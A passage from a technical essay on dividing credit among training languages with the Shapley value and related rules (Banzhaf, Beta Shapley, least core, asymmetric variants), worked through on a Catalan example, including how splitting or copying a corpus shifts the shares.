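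Kwon and Zou, like Wang and Jia (2022) in *Data Banzhaf*, use a stronger version of the null player axiom, which requires that a language that adds the same amount c to every coalition get exactly c. Given the other axioms, this follows from the weaker version. If we subtract from the table a game that has value c whenever the language is present, the language is a null player in the game that remains. Every other language is a null player in the subtracted game, so efficiency gives all of c to the language. The stronger version is necessary only without efficiency, because the other axioms would then allow a rule that doubles every share.

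### Why only one rule is left

The proof begins with games so simple that three of the axioms are enough to determine each language's share. For a set T of languages, let u_T be the game that assigns 1 to any coalition containing all of T and 0 to any other. Lee and colleagues call these elementary games. For example, if T is Spanish and Portuguese and the game's values are multiplied by some number d, a coalition gets d if it has both languages and 0 otherwise.

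1. Japanese never changes the payoff, so by the null player axiom it gets 0.
2. Adding Spanish to a coalition that has neither Spanish nor Portuguese yields 0, and so does adding Portuguese. The two are interchangeable, and by symmetry their shares are equal.
3. By efficiency the two equal shares add up to d, so each is d/2.

The same three steps work for any T. Each member gets d/|T| and everyone else gets nothing, whether d is positive or negative.

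Next, every table of payoffs is a sum of elementary games, each with its own multiplier d(T), which we can call the component of T. For a single language the component is its payoff alone. For a larger set, it is whatever the smaller components inside it fail to account for:

$$d(T)=v(T)-\sum_{\varnothing\neq R\subsetneq T} d(R)$$

Spanish and Portuguese together yield 0.72, while their separate payoffs sum to 1.08, so their component is −0.36. With components defined in this way, the payoff of any coalition S is the sum of the components of all the sets inside S, which is the same as writing v as the sum of the games d(T)u_T. Linearity then adds up the divisions of these games:

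$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

For the Catalan example, the calculation looks like this:

| Set T | Component d(T) | es | pt | ja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| es | 0.60 | 0.60 | | |
| pt | 0.48 | | 0.48 | |
| ja | 0.12 | | | 0.12 |
| es + pt | −0.36 | −0.18 | −0.18 | |
| es + ja | −0.06 | −0.03 | | −0.03 |
| pt + ja | −0.06 | | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| es + pt + ja | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
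| Sum | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The negative components measure overlap. The −0.36 combines the 0.30 nats shared only by Spanish and Portuguese with the 0.06 shared by all three languages. That 0.06 is counted three times in the single-language payoffs and subtracted three times in the pairs, so the last row adds it back once.

Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must therefore give 0.41, 0.29 and 0.08. This shows that at most one such rule exists. The average over joining orders is such a rule, because it satisfies all four axioms. Its shares sum to the full payoff because they do so in every order. Interchangeable languages get the same average because each order can be paired with the one in which the two have swapped places. When tables of payoffs add, marginal contributions add, and so do their averages. A null player's marginal contributions are all zero, so its average is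 zero. The two formulas must therefore agree, and a direct calculation in the game u_T shows why. The marginal contribution of a member of T is 1 if it is the last member of T to join and 0 otherwise. It is last in 1/|T| of the orders, so its average is 1/|T|.

All four axioms are needed. Without the null player axiom, a rule could split the total equally and give each language 0.26. Without symmetry, a rule could always add the languages in the order Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and give them 0.60, 0.12 and 0.06. Lee and colleagues drop symmetry on purpose because some players' data may be copied or altered from other players' data. Their method counts only orders in which the source comes before whatever derives from it. If the Portuguese corpus were a machine translation of the Spanish one, only the three orders with Spanish ahead of Portuguese would count, and Spanish, Portuguese and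 Japanese would get 0.58, 0.12 and 0.08.

Without linearity, rescaling the payoffs from training alone to the right total also satisfies the other three axioms, whenever those payoffs do not sum to zero. On Catalan they were 0.39, 0.31 and 0.08. Rescaling can violate linearity when there are two targets. Suppose that on the first target language A yields 1 nat alone, B yields nothing and the pair yields 1, while on the second A, B and the pair each yield 1. Rescaling each target separately gives A a total of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 nats, but adding the payoffs before rescaling gives it 1.33. The Shapley value of A is 1.5 either way.

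### Young's theorem: monotonicity in place of linearity

Linearity is the only one of the four axioms that relates different tables of payoffs, which it does by adding them together. This is convenient for test sets, but it may not be obvious what it has to do with dividing the gain on Catalan fairly. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young proved that one can single out the Shapley value without it.

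Young replaces additivity with a monotonicity condition. If the payoffs change so that a language's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, its share must not fall. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry, so the null player axiom need not be assumed either.

The proof relies mainly on the fact that a language's share is the same in any two games where its marginal contributions are the same, because the share cannot fall in going from either game to the other. In a game where every payoff is zero, all the languages are interchangeable and there is nothing to divide, so each gets 0. A null player in any other game also has marginal contributions of zero, so it gets 0 too.

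The rest is an induction on the number of nonzero components. Spanish does not belong to the Portuguese component, the Japanese component or the component of that pair. Setting those three to zero leaves the marginal contributions of Spanish unchanged, so its share is the same as in a game with only the other four components. If the theorem holds for games with fewer nonzero components, that share is the Shapley value, 0.41. The same argument covers every language that is missing from at least one nonzero component. Any languages that belong to all of them are interchangeable, so by efficiency and symmetry they split the remaining gain equally, as they do under the Shapley value.

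Suppose that the Portuguese corpus gets worse, so that every coalition with Portuguese in it loses 0.12 nats. Nothing that Spanish adds to any coalition has changed. Under the Shapley value, Portuguese drops from 0.29 to 0.17 and Spanish stays at 0.41. Under the rescaled training-alone scores, Spanish falls from 0.39 to 0.37 for no reason of its own. (Percentages do move under the Shapley value: Spanish rises from 53% to 62%, because the total has shrunk to 0.66.)

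The theorem helps a reader who doubts linearity by replacing it with the easier condition that a language's share should depend only on what it adds, and should not fall when it adds more. The one rule left turns out to be linear, so linearity follows without being assumed. The theorem does not help a reader who thinks that something besides marginal contributions, such as the cost of collecting a corpus, should count.

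### Rules without efficiency

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, asked what happens if one gives up efficiency. They had in mind values that describe a player's prospects in a game, and granted that for fair division efficiency is a "natural requirement". They kept linearity, symmetry and a version of the stronger null player axiom, and added that no share may be negative when adding players never lowers the payoff. The rules that satisfy these conditions are the semivalues:

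$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{s=0}^{K-1}\omega_s\,\bar\Delta_i(s),\qquad \omega_s\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{s=0}^{K-1}\omega_s=1$$

Here Δ̄_i(s) is the average marginal contribution of i to coalitions of size s, and the weights ω are free. The Shapley value gives every size the weight 1/K. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on size K − 1. The Banzhaf value counts every coalition equally, so each size's weight is proportional to the number of coalitions of that size. With ten languages, the Banzhaf value gives sizes four and five about 25% each and the empty coalition 0.2%, while the Shapley value gives every size 10%.

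Dubey and colleagues also showed that these rules are variations on a single procedure. Every other language joins a coalition independently with probability t, and Spanish is credited with its expected marginal contribution to that coalition. On Catalan, this expected contribution is 0.60 − 0.42t + 0.06t². At t = 0 no other language is present, which gives the 0.60 from training alone. At t = 1 all of them are present, which gives the leave-one-out score of 0.24. Setting t = ½ gives the Banzhaf value, 0.405, and averaging evenly over all t between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value, 0.41. They proved that every semivalue that is defined for any number of players and unaffected by adding null players is an average of this kind for some distribution of t.

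Beta Shapley, the family that Kwon and Zou proposed, draws t from a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1. Beta(1,1) is the ordinary Shapley value. Raising the first parameter shifts weight towards small coalitions, while raising the second shifts it towards large ones, and Beta(1,β) approaches leave-one-out as β grows. For the Catalan example the rules compare as follows:

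| Rule | Weights on sizes 0, 1, 2 | es | pt | ja | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| Beta(4,1)-Shapley | 10/15, 4/15, 1/15 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.405 | 0.285 | 0.075 | 0.765 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

The 0.015 missing from the Banzhaf row comes from the three-way component. A member of T is credited with d(T) only if all the other members have already joined, which happens with probability t raised to the power |T| − 1. At t = ½, each member of a pair gets half of the pair's component, so nothing is lost. Each of the three languages gets only a quarter of the three-way component of 0.06, so the last quarter, 0.015, goes to nobody. The shares of a component of size k always add up to the whole component only if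 the average of t^(k−1) is 1/k, and only the even distribution over t meets this condition for every k. The Shapley value is therefore the only efficient semivalue. Kwon and Zou prove the more general result that any two semivalues with the same sum in every game are identical.

Ghorbani and Zou's often-used justification of the Shapley value for training data contains a mistake on this point. They state that the null player, symmetry and additivity conditions fix the Shapley value up to a constant factor. But the Banzhaf value satisfies all three, and its values on Catalan are not a constant multiple of the Shapley values, since the ratio is 0.99 for Spanish and 0.94 for Japanese. They also reject leave-one-out for failing their conditions, although it meets all three. It fails efficiency, which is not one of their conditions.

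### Rankings, differences and payments

Kwon and Zou consider efficiency inessential in machine learning. Multiplying every Shapley value by a positive constant changes their sum but not their order, so values with the wrong total can work just as well for finding bad training data. Wang and Jia add that a payoff such as accuracy is usually not money, so there is no particular reason for the values to add up to it. They prefer the Banzhaf value because its rankings are more stable when training is noisy.

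There is evidence that giving up efficiency can help, at least when valuing single training examples. Kwon and Zou looked for deliberately mislabelled examples in 15 datasets. Beta(16,1), which gives much more weight to small coalitions, had an average F1 score of 0.458, against 0.411 for the Shapley value and 0.178 for leave-one-out. They attribute this to one more example hardly changing a model that already has many. With 200 examples, the marginal contributions of clean and mislabelled data were indistinguishable in coalitions larger than about 150. The Shapley value did slightly better when they removed the lowest-valued examples one by one.

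The explanation applies poorly to a game with ten languages, where the last language to join may still add a good deal. Giving small coalitions more weight also makes the baseline problem worse. In the Catalan example, the untrained baseline raised each Shapley value by 2 nats, and it would raise each Beta(4,1) value by 4 nats.

Multiplying every value by a constant preserves the ranking, but switching from the Shapley value to another semivalue is not a rescaling and can change the ranking. For example, when Portuguese is a perfect substitute for Spanish, leave-one-out puts Japanese first and the Shapley value puts it last. Shapley and Banzhaf values can't disagree in this way with only three languages, because they then differ by the same amount for every language (0.005 on Catalan), but they can with four. Suppose that A beats B by 0.10 nats when each trains alone, trails B by 0.07 when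 each trains with either one of the other two languages, and ties with B when each trains with both. The Shapley value then puts A ahead by 0.01 nats, and the Banzhaf value puts B ahead by 0.01. A developer who needs only a ranking can do without efficiency, but still needs some other reason to choose one semivalue over another.

Cao and colleagues use the values for something between ranking and dividing. Their scaling law normalizes the values by subtracting the largest one for a target from each value and taking the exponential, so the results would change if every value doubled. For Catalan, Shapley and Banzhaf values both give 1 for Spanish, 0.89 for Portuguese and 0.72 for Japanese. The law weights these numbers by the mixture ratios and never uses the sum of the shares.

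The shares of a payment must add up to the total. Suppose a developer sets aside €780,000 for the suppliers of the three corpora, or €1,000 for each thousandth of a nat gained on Catalan. Under the Shapley value, the suppliers receive €410,000, €290,000 and €80,000. Leave-one-out would leave €360,000 unspent, and training alone would exceed the budget by €420,000. Percentages must also add up, because readers are likely to take "Spanish accounts for 53% of the gain" to mean that the other languages account for 47%.

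One can rescale other semivalues to sum to the right total. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) describes this as a common last step for Banzhaf values, and on Catalan it gives 0.413, 0.291 and 0.076. The rescaled values satisfy efficiency, symmetry and, wherever the raw values do not sum to zero, the null player axiom. By the uniqueness theorem they must then break linearity, which happens because the scaling factor differs from one table of payoffs to the next. A community that sold its text under such a rule could receive a different amount depending on whether the developer settled up for Catalan and Chinese separately or together.

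## What each axiom fails to guarantee

Each axiom guarantees less than its name suggests, so a division can satisfy all four and still mislead a developer or seem unfair to the people who supplied the text.

### Efficiency and the effect of removing a language

Efficiency guarantees that the shares add up to the whole gain, but not that each share equals the gain lost by dropping that language. Spanish's share of the gain on Catalan is 0.41 nats, but dropping Spanish would reduce that gain by 0.24 nats.

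A language's share can be positive even when removing that language would raise the total payoff. Suppose that Japanese text interferes a little with Catalan once Spanish and Portuguese are both in the mixture, so that the three languages together yield 0.70 and every other payoff stays as before. Spanish and Portuguese without Japanese yield 0.72, so the developer would do better to drop Japanese. Its Shapley value is still about 0.05, the average of the 0.12 it adds when it joins first, the 0.06 when it joins second and the −0.02 when it joins last.

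In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) call a player a contextual distractor if it lowers the payoff when it joins all the other players, whatever it does in smaller coalitions. Their players are regions of a photograph, and their payoff is a classifier's score for one label. In one experiment, they put a red marker on every dog picture and some of the cat pictures. This made the marker a cue for dogs, which could lower the "cat" score on a complete picture of a cat.

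Shapley shares can differ greatly from the effect of removing the players who receive them. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives a game with four useful players, worth 6, 8, 12 and 14 points, and two distractors that add 5 points each. A coalition earns a 60-point bonus only if it has all four useful players and neither distractor. Removing both distractors from the full group therefore raises the total from 50 to 100 points, yet the Shapley value gives each distractor +3. Leave-one-out does no better, since removing a single distractor loses its 5 points without restoring the bonus.

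Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object more generally to reading shares as advice. They write about explanations of single predictions, where the players are a model's input features, not its training data. In their example, a model scores a person by 2 − (x − 1)², and a person with x = 1 has the highest possible score. The Shapley value of x is +2, which might encourage the person to raise x and so lower the score. Spanish's 0.41 could be misread in the same way. It comes from comparing mixtures with and without Spanish, so it is no evidence that a larger Spanish ratio would help.

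These cases count against using the shares to estimate the effect of removing languages. A team with a full table of payoffs doesn't need to use them this way, because the table already contains the effect of removing any language or group of languages. Without a table, measuring the effect of removing each of seven languages in turn takes eight models, compared with 127 for exact Shapley values. Readers who see only the published shares can't recover these effects.

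### Languages that earn more alone

Spanish's 0.41 is also less than the 0.60 it yields alone, which no division in the core would allow. In symbols, a division x is in the core if

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}}x_i=v(\mathcal{K}),\qquad \sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)\ \text{ for every coalition } S$$

The core is empty on Catalan, as shown earlier, and on any target where the payoffs from training on each language alone add up to more than the joint payoff, which is common when languages overlap. Using an untrained baseline widens this gap. With the extra 6 nats from before, the single-language payoffs would add up to 19.20 nats, compared with a joint payoff of 6.78.

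The Shapley value lies in the core of any convex game, meaning one where a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. Nagarajan and colleagues credit this result to a later paper by Shapley. When languages substitute for each other, their marginal contributions do shrink as the coalition grows.

When the core is empty, the least core relaxes it by letting each coalition receive up to ε less than its payoff. It uses the smallest ε for which some division exists. On Catalan, Spanish must get at least 0.60 − ε, and Portuguese and Japanese together at least 0.54 − ε. The total is 0.78, so ε must be at least 0.18. At 0.18, only one division meets all the conditions: 0.42 for Spanish, 0.30 for Portuguese and 0.06 for Japanese. The Shapley values are 0.41, 0.29 and 0.08, and their largest shortfall is 0.19, for Spanish. Any division of the 0.78 nats leaves some coalition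 at least 0.18 short, so Spanish's shortfall has little to do with Shapley's rule.

The two rules can disagree much more than this. In the game with the 60-point bonus, two common ways of choosing a division from the least core give each distractor −10, while the Shapley value gives each +3. But the least core often contains many divisions, and Kera and colleagues got +5 for one distractor and −25 for the other when they took whichever division a linear-programming solver returned. The least core can also give positive credit to a harmful language. In the version of the Catalan game where Japanese interferes, it gives Japanese 0.06, slightly more than the Shapley value does. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the least core gives a distractor less credit than the Shapley value under certain conditions, but their guarantee weakens as ε grows, and overlap between languages makes ε large (0.22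 in this game).

*Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) argues that the core matters in a data market because a core division gives the prices a buyer must pay to keep every provider's data available. For the Catalan suppliers, no such prices fit within the €780,000 budget. The paper also tested the least core on single training examples by removing the highest-valued ones in blocks of 5% and retraining. On most datasets, the examples that the least core ranked highest mattered more to the model than those that the Shapley value ranked highest, but on one dataset they mattered less.

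### Linearity and the weights on target languages

Linearity is useful because it lets us compute shares separately for each target language and add them later, but the least core does not satisfy it. Linearity does not determine how much weight each target should get, and in the earlier example with Japanese and English, the choice of weights could change which language ranked first.

Any total loss across languages weights them somehow, even if a team never discusses the weights. Cao and colleagues test on 0.1% of each corpus, about 788 million tokens of Chinese and 12 million of Standard Malay. Averaging the loss over all those tokens would count Chinese about 66 times as heavily as Malay. They instead add up the average loss for each language, and they try two sets of weights. One weights all languages equally, and the other divides each language's loss by the loss of a model trained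 on that language alone, so that hard languages do not dominate. Changing the weights lowered English's share of the mixture that their scaling law recommends from 26.0% to 18.1%. It raised Finnish's share from 5.3% to 10.3% and Croatian's from 6.8% to 12.0%, even though the Shapley values were the same under both sets of weights.

Linearity at least makes these choices easy to inspect. If a team publishes one column of shares per target, readers can apply their own weights without training any models, and can find the ratio of weights at which a ranking changes.

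Linearity is about adding payoffs, such as losses on two test sets. It does not guarantee that the effects of languages add up, so a coalition's payoff can differ from the sum of its members' shares. For example, Portuguese and Japanese have shares of 0.29 and 0.08 on Catalan, which add up to 0.37, but a model trained on both yields 0.54. The scaling law of Cao and colleagues multiplies each language's normalized value by its mixture ratio and adds the products, which is an assumption about training that needs its own evidence.

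Kumar and colleagues trust additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums, less than any other axiom. Writing about feature explanations, they object that the sum of two games often has no clear meaning, and they cite a textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, the other axioms would allow a rule that gives null players nothing and splits the total equally among the rest, so each language would get 0.26 on Catalan. Kumar and colleagues also show that additivity does not guarantee informative values. When a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, every input gets the same Shapley value, even if one is far larger than the others.

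The objection that additivity lacks a clear meaning is weaker for languages, because a test loss is a sum over tokens, as Ghorbani and Zou point out for test examples. Young's theorem also derives the Shapley value without assuming additivity. The example with multiplied inputs still applies. If a gain appears only when two languages are both in the mixture, they split it equally, even if one contributes 40 billion tokens and the other 1 billion.

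### Changing the metric

Shares of a fall in loss are not shares of a fall in perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, roughly the number of tokens among which the model is hesitating, and many papers report it instead of the loss. As with e^(−loss), linearity gives no way to convert the shares. Here are the Catalan payoffs recomputed as falls in perplexity:

| Payoff | Spanish | Portuguese | Japanese |
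|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss, original baseline | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| Fall in perplexity, original baseline | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Fall in loss, untrained baseline | 36% | 34% | 31% |
| Fall in perplexity, untrained baseline | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The last row is nearly useless. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a perplexity of about 100,000. In the example, training on any single language brings it below 250, so Spanish and Japanese differ only within the small range that remains.

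Switching from nats to perplexity can also reverse the order of two languages. Suppose A alone yields 0.30 nats and B alone yields 0.20, while A with a third language C yields 0.80 and B with C yields 0.92. In this three-player game, B's Shapley value is 0.01 nats higher than A's. Measured in perplexity, A's is higher, because a nat gained when the loss is high lowers perplexity by more than a nat gained when the loss is low.

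Accuracy is a little easier to handle, because it rises roughly in a straight line with e^(−loss) on several of the tests that Cao and colleagues ran. Where that holds, a team can compute the shares of e^(−loss) and multiply them by the slope, which is about 4 for English on HellaSwag. The fit was much looser on a Japanese test of what pronouns refer to (R² = 0.675). The line also fails for an untrained model, predicting 9.8% accuracy on HellaSwag when guessing among the four endings gives 25%. The conversion is therefore safest when the baseline model has already learned something.

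### Languages that contribute nothing

With an untrained baseline, the null player axiom excludes almost no languages. A new model learns something from almost any text, if only that some tokens are more common than others, so even a language that is otherwise useless for the target gets some credit.

Harmful data can earn credit in the same way. Lee and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits from eight providers, each supplying 100 images. One provider, the "poisoner", supplied copies of other providers' images with the labels randomly changed. In coalitions of about 100 images, or roughly ten per digit, even the poisoner's images raised accuracy on average. The classifier labels each image based on the most similar training images. Lee and colleagues suggest that with so few examples per digit, extra ones steadied it even when they were noisy. The Shapley value gives every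 coalition size equal weight, so gains in these small coalitions count toward the poisoner's credit.

Tiny positive shares may also be noise. Two training runs on the same languages end at slightly different losses because of random choices such as the model's starting weights. Suppose this randomness has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats per run, independently for each model. Each Shapley value then has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.013 nats with three languages, and 0.006 with seven, where each share averages over more models. Japanese's 0.08 would be well above this error, but a share of 0.01 could easily belong to a null language. At the earlier rate of €1,000 per thousandth of a nat, that language's supplier would receive €10,000 by chance.

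Using a baseline that has already learned the general features of text removes most of the unearned credit languages get for teaching them. Repeating some runs with different random choices shows how large a share must be to exceed random variation.

The normalized values in Cao and colleagues' scaling law do not satisfy the axiom. A language with a raw value of 0 on Catalan would get e^(0 − 0.41), or 0.66, compared with 0.72 for Japanese and 1 for Spanish. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the choice on the grounds that it predicts better. An alternative that keeps zero at zero gave larger errors on all seven test languages, for example 0.039 for German, compared with 0.016 for the normalized values. That is a good reason to use the normalized values for prediction, but not for identifying languages that contributed nothing.

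### Symmetry, scarcity and cost

Symmetry rules out bonuses for scarce text, just as it does for collection costs or numbers of speakers. In a game where ten languages split 50 billion tokens equally, each supplies 5 billion. That is over 40% of Cao and colleagues' Standard Malay text and 0.6% of their Chinese text. If Malay and Chinese helped some third language equally in every coalition, they would still get the same share.

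This can seem unfair to the people who collected the Malay text, but speaker numbers and collection costs are better handled outside the division of credit. The number of speakers can enter through the weights on target languages, since it measures how many people benefit from a model that is good at Malay. Costs can be reimbursed before the money is divided. If collecting the Spanish and Portuguese corpora cost €50,000 each and the Japanese one cost €200,000, a funder with €780,000 could reimburse all three and divide the remaining €480,000 by Shapley value. Japanese would then receive about €249,000 instead of €80,000, and everyone could see how much of that was credit and how much was cost.

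### When one corpus derives from another

The Shapley value also treats every joining order as equally likely. This is harder to defend when one corpus is a translation of another, because half of the orders put the translation before its original. In the extreme case, Zheng, Huang and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) that if someone adds an exact copy of every dataset as a separate player, the copies together take half of the total credit.

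Kumar and colleagues object to averaging over all orders for a different reason. They argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want one particular comparison, and that it is not clear an average over every possible comparison summarizes anything. Their example is a beetle whose wings grow long only at certain temperatures and only if it has either of two mutations. People prefer the temperature as the explanation because it is necessary, while either mutation can replace the other. The Shapley value partly reflects this preference, since it would give the temperature two thirds of the credit and each mutation one sixth, as in Shapley's glove market. With text, the case for restricting the comparisons is strongest when there is a record of which texts came from which others.

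Asymmetric Data Shapley, the method of Zheng and colleagues, relies on such records. It puts the players into ordered groups G₁, G₂ and so on, with originals in earlier groups and whatever derives from them in later ones. It considers only orders that finish one group before starting the next, with every order within a group equally likely. Each group then receives in total exactly what it adds to the groups before it, so a group of exact copies gets nothing if duplicating the data leaves the model unchanged.

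The Priority-Aware Shapley Value of Lee and colleagues, which came up earlier, uses pairwise rules such as "Spanish before Portuguese" instead of groups and leaves unrelated players free to join at any point. It also gives each player i a positive weight λ_i. The probability of a permitted order π is

$$p(\pi)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{K}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M_t|}{\sum_{k\in M_t}\lambda_k}$$

Here π_t is the player in position t, and M_t is the set of candidates for that position, meaning those of the first t players that none of the other t − 1 has to follow. Candidates with larger weights tend to come later. Lee and colleagues suggest larger weights for data that is less trusted or carries more legal risk. With equal weights, all permitted orders are equally likely.

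If the Portuguese corpus is a machine translation of the Spanish one, the rules divide the 0.78 nats as follows:

| Rule | Spanish | Portuguese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Groups: Spanish and Japanese, then Portuguese | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Groups: Spanish, then Portuguese and Japanese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Spanish before Portuguese, equal weights | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
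| Spanish before Portuguese, Japanese weight 4 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Spanish before Portuguese, Japanese weight ¼ | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

All the asymmetric rules reduce Portuguese's share to 0.12, the gain it adds once Spanish is included. The grouped rules also require choosing a group for Japanese, even though Japanese has nothing to do with the translation. Zheng and colleagues group players that have the same required predecessors, which selects the first grouping, but the pairwise rule doesn't require a grouping.

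Ordered groups also reduce the number of training runs, because the method never uses coalitions that break the order. Ten languages in two groups of five need 62 models instead of 1,023.

Some evidence suggests that the difference matters, though none of it comes from languages. Zheng and colleagues simulated 100 small data markets and added copies of the original data in two rounds. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the originals' credit fell to a half and then to a third, although the model did not improve. Under their method, the originals' credit stayed the same. When they instead added new examples of an underrepresented class, the model improved, but the ordinary Shapley value gave those examples almost nothing and credited most of the gain to the original data. In the digit experiment, Lee and colleagues found that the ordinary Shapley value gave a positive value to a provider who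 had only copied other people's images. A simple two-group ordering did too, but the full set of pairwise rules could make that value negative.

Both methods give up symmetry between an original and anything derived from it. Zheng and colleagues keep symmetry within each group. Lee and colleagues replace it with several conditions, including maximal support. Under this condition, if a gain appears only when a whole set of players is present, any member that another member derives from gets none of it. This protects Spanish when its translation only repeats it, but works against Spanish when the two complement each other. If parallel Spanish and Portuguese text helped the model with Catalan in a way that neither corpus could alone, all of that gain would go to the Portuguese translation.

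Someone also has to specify the order, and the resulting values depend on it. Kumar and colleagues had already criticized an earlier asymmetric method for features because its results are sensitive to how much the analyst knows in advance. Lee and colleagues tested this sensitivity on a model that predicts income from census data by adding or deleting one precedence rule at a time. Most changes moved the values by less than 5% overall, but a few moved them much more. They recommend checking those few rules most carefully, and varying each player's weight to see whose credit depends on it. For web text, a developer may not know which of two parallel corpora came first, or whether a person or a machine translated them. If the order is a guess, the ordinary Shapley value at least does not favour whichever supplier the guess puts first.

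## How splitting or merging languages changes the shares

The four axioms assume a fixed list of players, so a team must first decide what counts as one language. It can enter Portuguese as one player or as two, European and Brazilian. It can merge Croatian and Serbian, which many linguists treat as standard forms of one language, or keep them separate. These choices can change the shares of all the languages, including those that were not split or merged.

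### Splitting Portuguese in two

Suppose the Portuguese corpus in the Catalan example has a European half and a Brazilian half, and either half alone lowers the loss on Catalan as much as both together. The payoffs stay the same, except that "Portuguese" now means "at least one of the two varieties". The game now has four players and 24 joining orders.

Portuguese text adds 0.48 nats when it comes first, 0.27 on average when one other language is already there, and 0.12 when both are. If Portuguese is a single player, each case has a weight of one third, so its value is 0.29. If Portuguese is split into two varieties, the first to join adds the full gain and the second adds nothing. The first of the two tends to join earlier than a single player would. No other language is ahead of it in half of the orders, one is in a third, and both are in a sixth. The combined value of Portuguese is therefore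 0.48/2 + 0.27/3 + 0.12/6 = 0.35.

Spanish falls to 0.355, because its chance of joining before any Portuguese text drops from one half to one third. Further splits continue the trend:

| Portuguese varieties | Spanish | Portuguese, combined | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.355 | 0.35 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.327 | 0.381 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.272 | 0.443 | 0.065 |
| ever more | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

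The text is the same in every row. Portuguese overtakes Spanish when it is counted as three varieties. As the number of varieties grows, its share approaches the full gain it could achieve alone, and the shares of the other two languages approach what they add after it. At the earlier rate of €1,000 per thousandth of a nat, registering two varieties instead of one would earn the Portuguese supplier an extra €60,000.

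All four axioms hold in every row. With two varieties, the shares add up to 0.78, and the varieties get 0.175 each because they are interchangeable. No player is null, so the null-player axiom holds trivially. Linearity relates games with different payoffs but the same players, so it doesn't apply between rows with different players. None of the axioms relates a three-player game to a four-player game.

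Splitting a language could also change the payoffs in the multilingual pretraining game of Cao and colleagues, because each coalition mixes its languages in equal parts. If the total number of tokens is fixed, splitting Portuguese in two would raise its proportion of the full mixture from a third to a half in a game with three languages, and from 10% to 18% in a game with ten.

Splitting Portuguese into varieties lowers its normalized value on Catalan from 0.89 to e^(0.175 − 0.355), or 0.84, for each variety, while the value for Japanese rises from 0.72 to 0.76. A scaling law that multiplies these values by mixture ratios would therefore give a token of Portuguese text less weight after the split, even though the combined share of Portuguese went up.

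### Copies

The arithmetic would be the same if a supplier submitted one corpus twice under two names. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, studied this for games with diminishing returns, where a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. The Catalan example is such a game. They prove that under the Shapley value a player never loses by copying its data once, and they derive the shift in weights from thirds to a half, a third and a sixth for three players.

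The Banzhaf value provably gives a player and its single copy, together, exactly what the player had before. When Portuguese is copied, its combined share of the Catalan gain stays at 0.285, but Spanish falls from 0.405 to about 0.32, so the total falls from 0.765 to 0.675. If a team rescales the Banzhaf values to add up to 0.78, copying raises the Portuguese share from 0.29 to 0.33. Leave-one-out gives both copies zero, as it does with any perfect substitutes.

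### The shell company attack

In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) study splitting without copying, with groups of data points as the players. The usual method, like treating languages as players, applies Shapley's formula to the groups and ignores their members. A supplier can then raise its total share by dividing its data among subsidiaries, which the paper calls a shell company attack.

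Their first result gives a condition under which the attack works. Suppose that all groups hold random samples from one distribution, so that the expected payoff Ū(s) depends only on the number of data points s. Write g(s) = Ū(s+1) − Ū(s) for the gain from adding one data point to s others. Splitting any group raises its expected total if every s satisfies

$$g(s)-g(s+1)>g(s+1)-g(s+2)$$

Economists call this condition prudence. With diminishing returns, it means the gain drops steeply at first and then more and more gently. Learning curves often have this shape. For example, the condition holds whenever the loss falls with data size D as B/D^β, the data term in Cao and colleagues' scaling law.

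Languages are not samples from one distribution, so the result does not apply to them directly. The formula behind its proof does carry over, because the algebra works for any payoffs. Let a and b be the two halves of a split language, and define their overlap in the company of a coalition S as

$$o(S)=v(S\cup\{a\})+v(S\cup\{b\})-v(S)-v(S\cup\{a,b\})$$

If there are M other languages, and ō(m) is the average overlap over coalitions of m of them, the split changes the combined value by

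$$\frac{1}{(M+1)(M+2)}\sum_{m=0}^{M}(M-2m)\,\bar o(m)$$

The overlap between a language's two halves counts positively in small coalitions and negatively in large ones. Splitting therefore raises the language's total share when the halves overlap more on their own than after other languages have supplied much of the same material. For Portuguese, the overlap is 0.48 with no other language present and 0.12 with both of the others, so the increase is (0.48 − 0.12)/6 = 0.06, as before.

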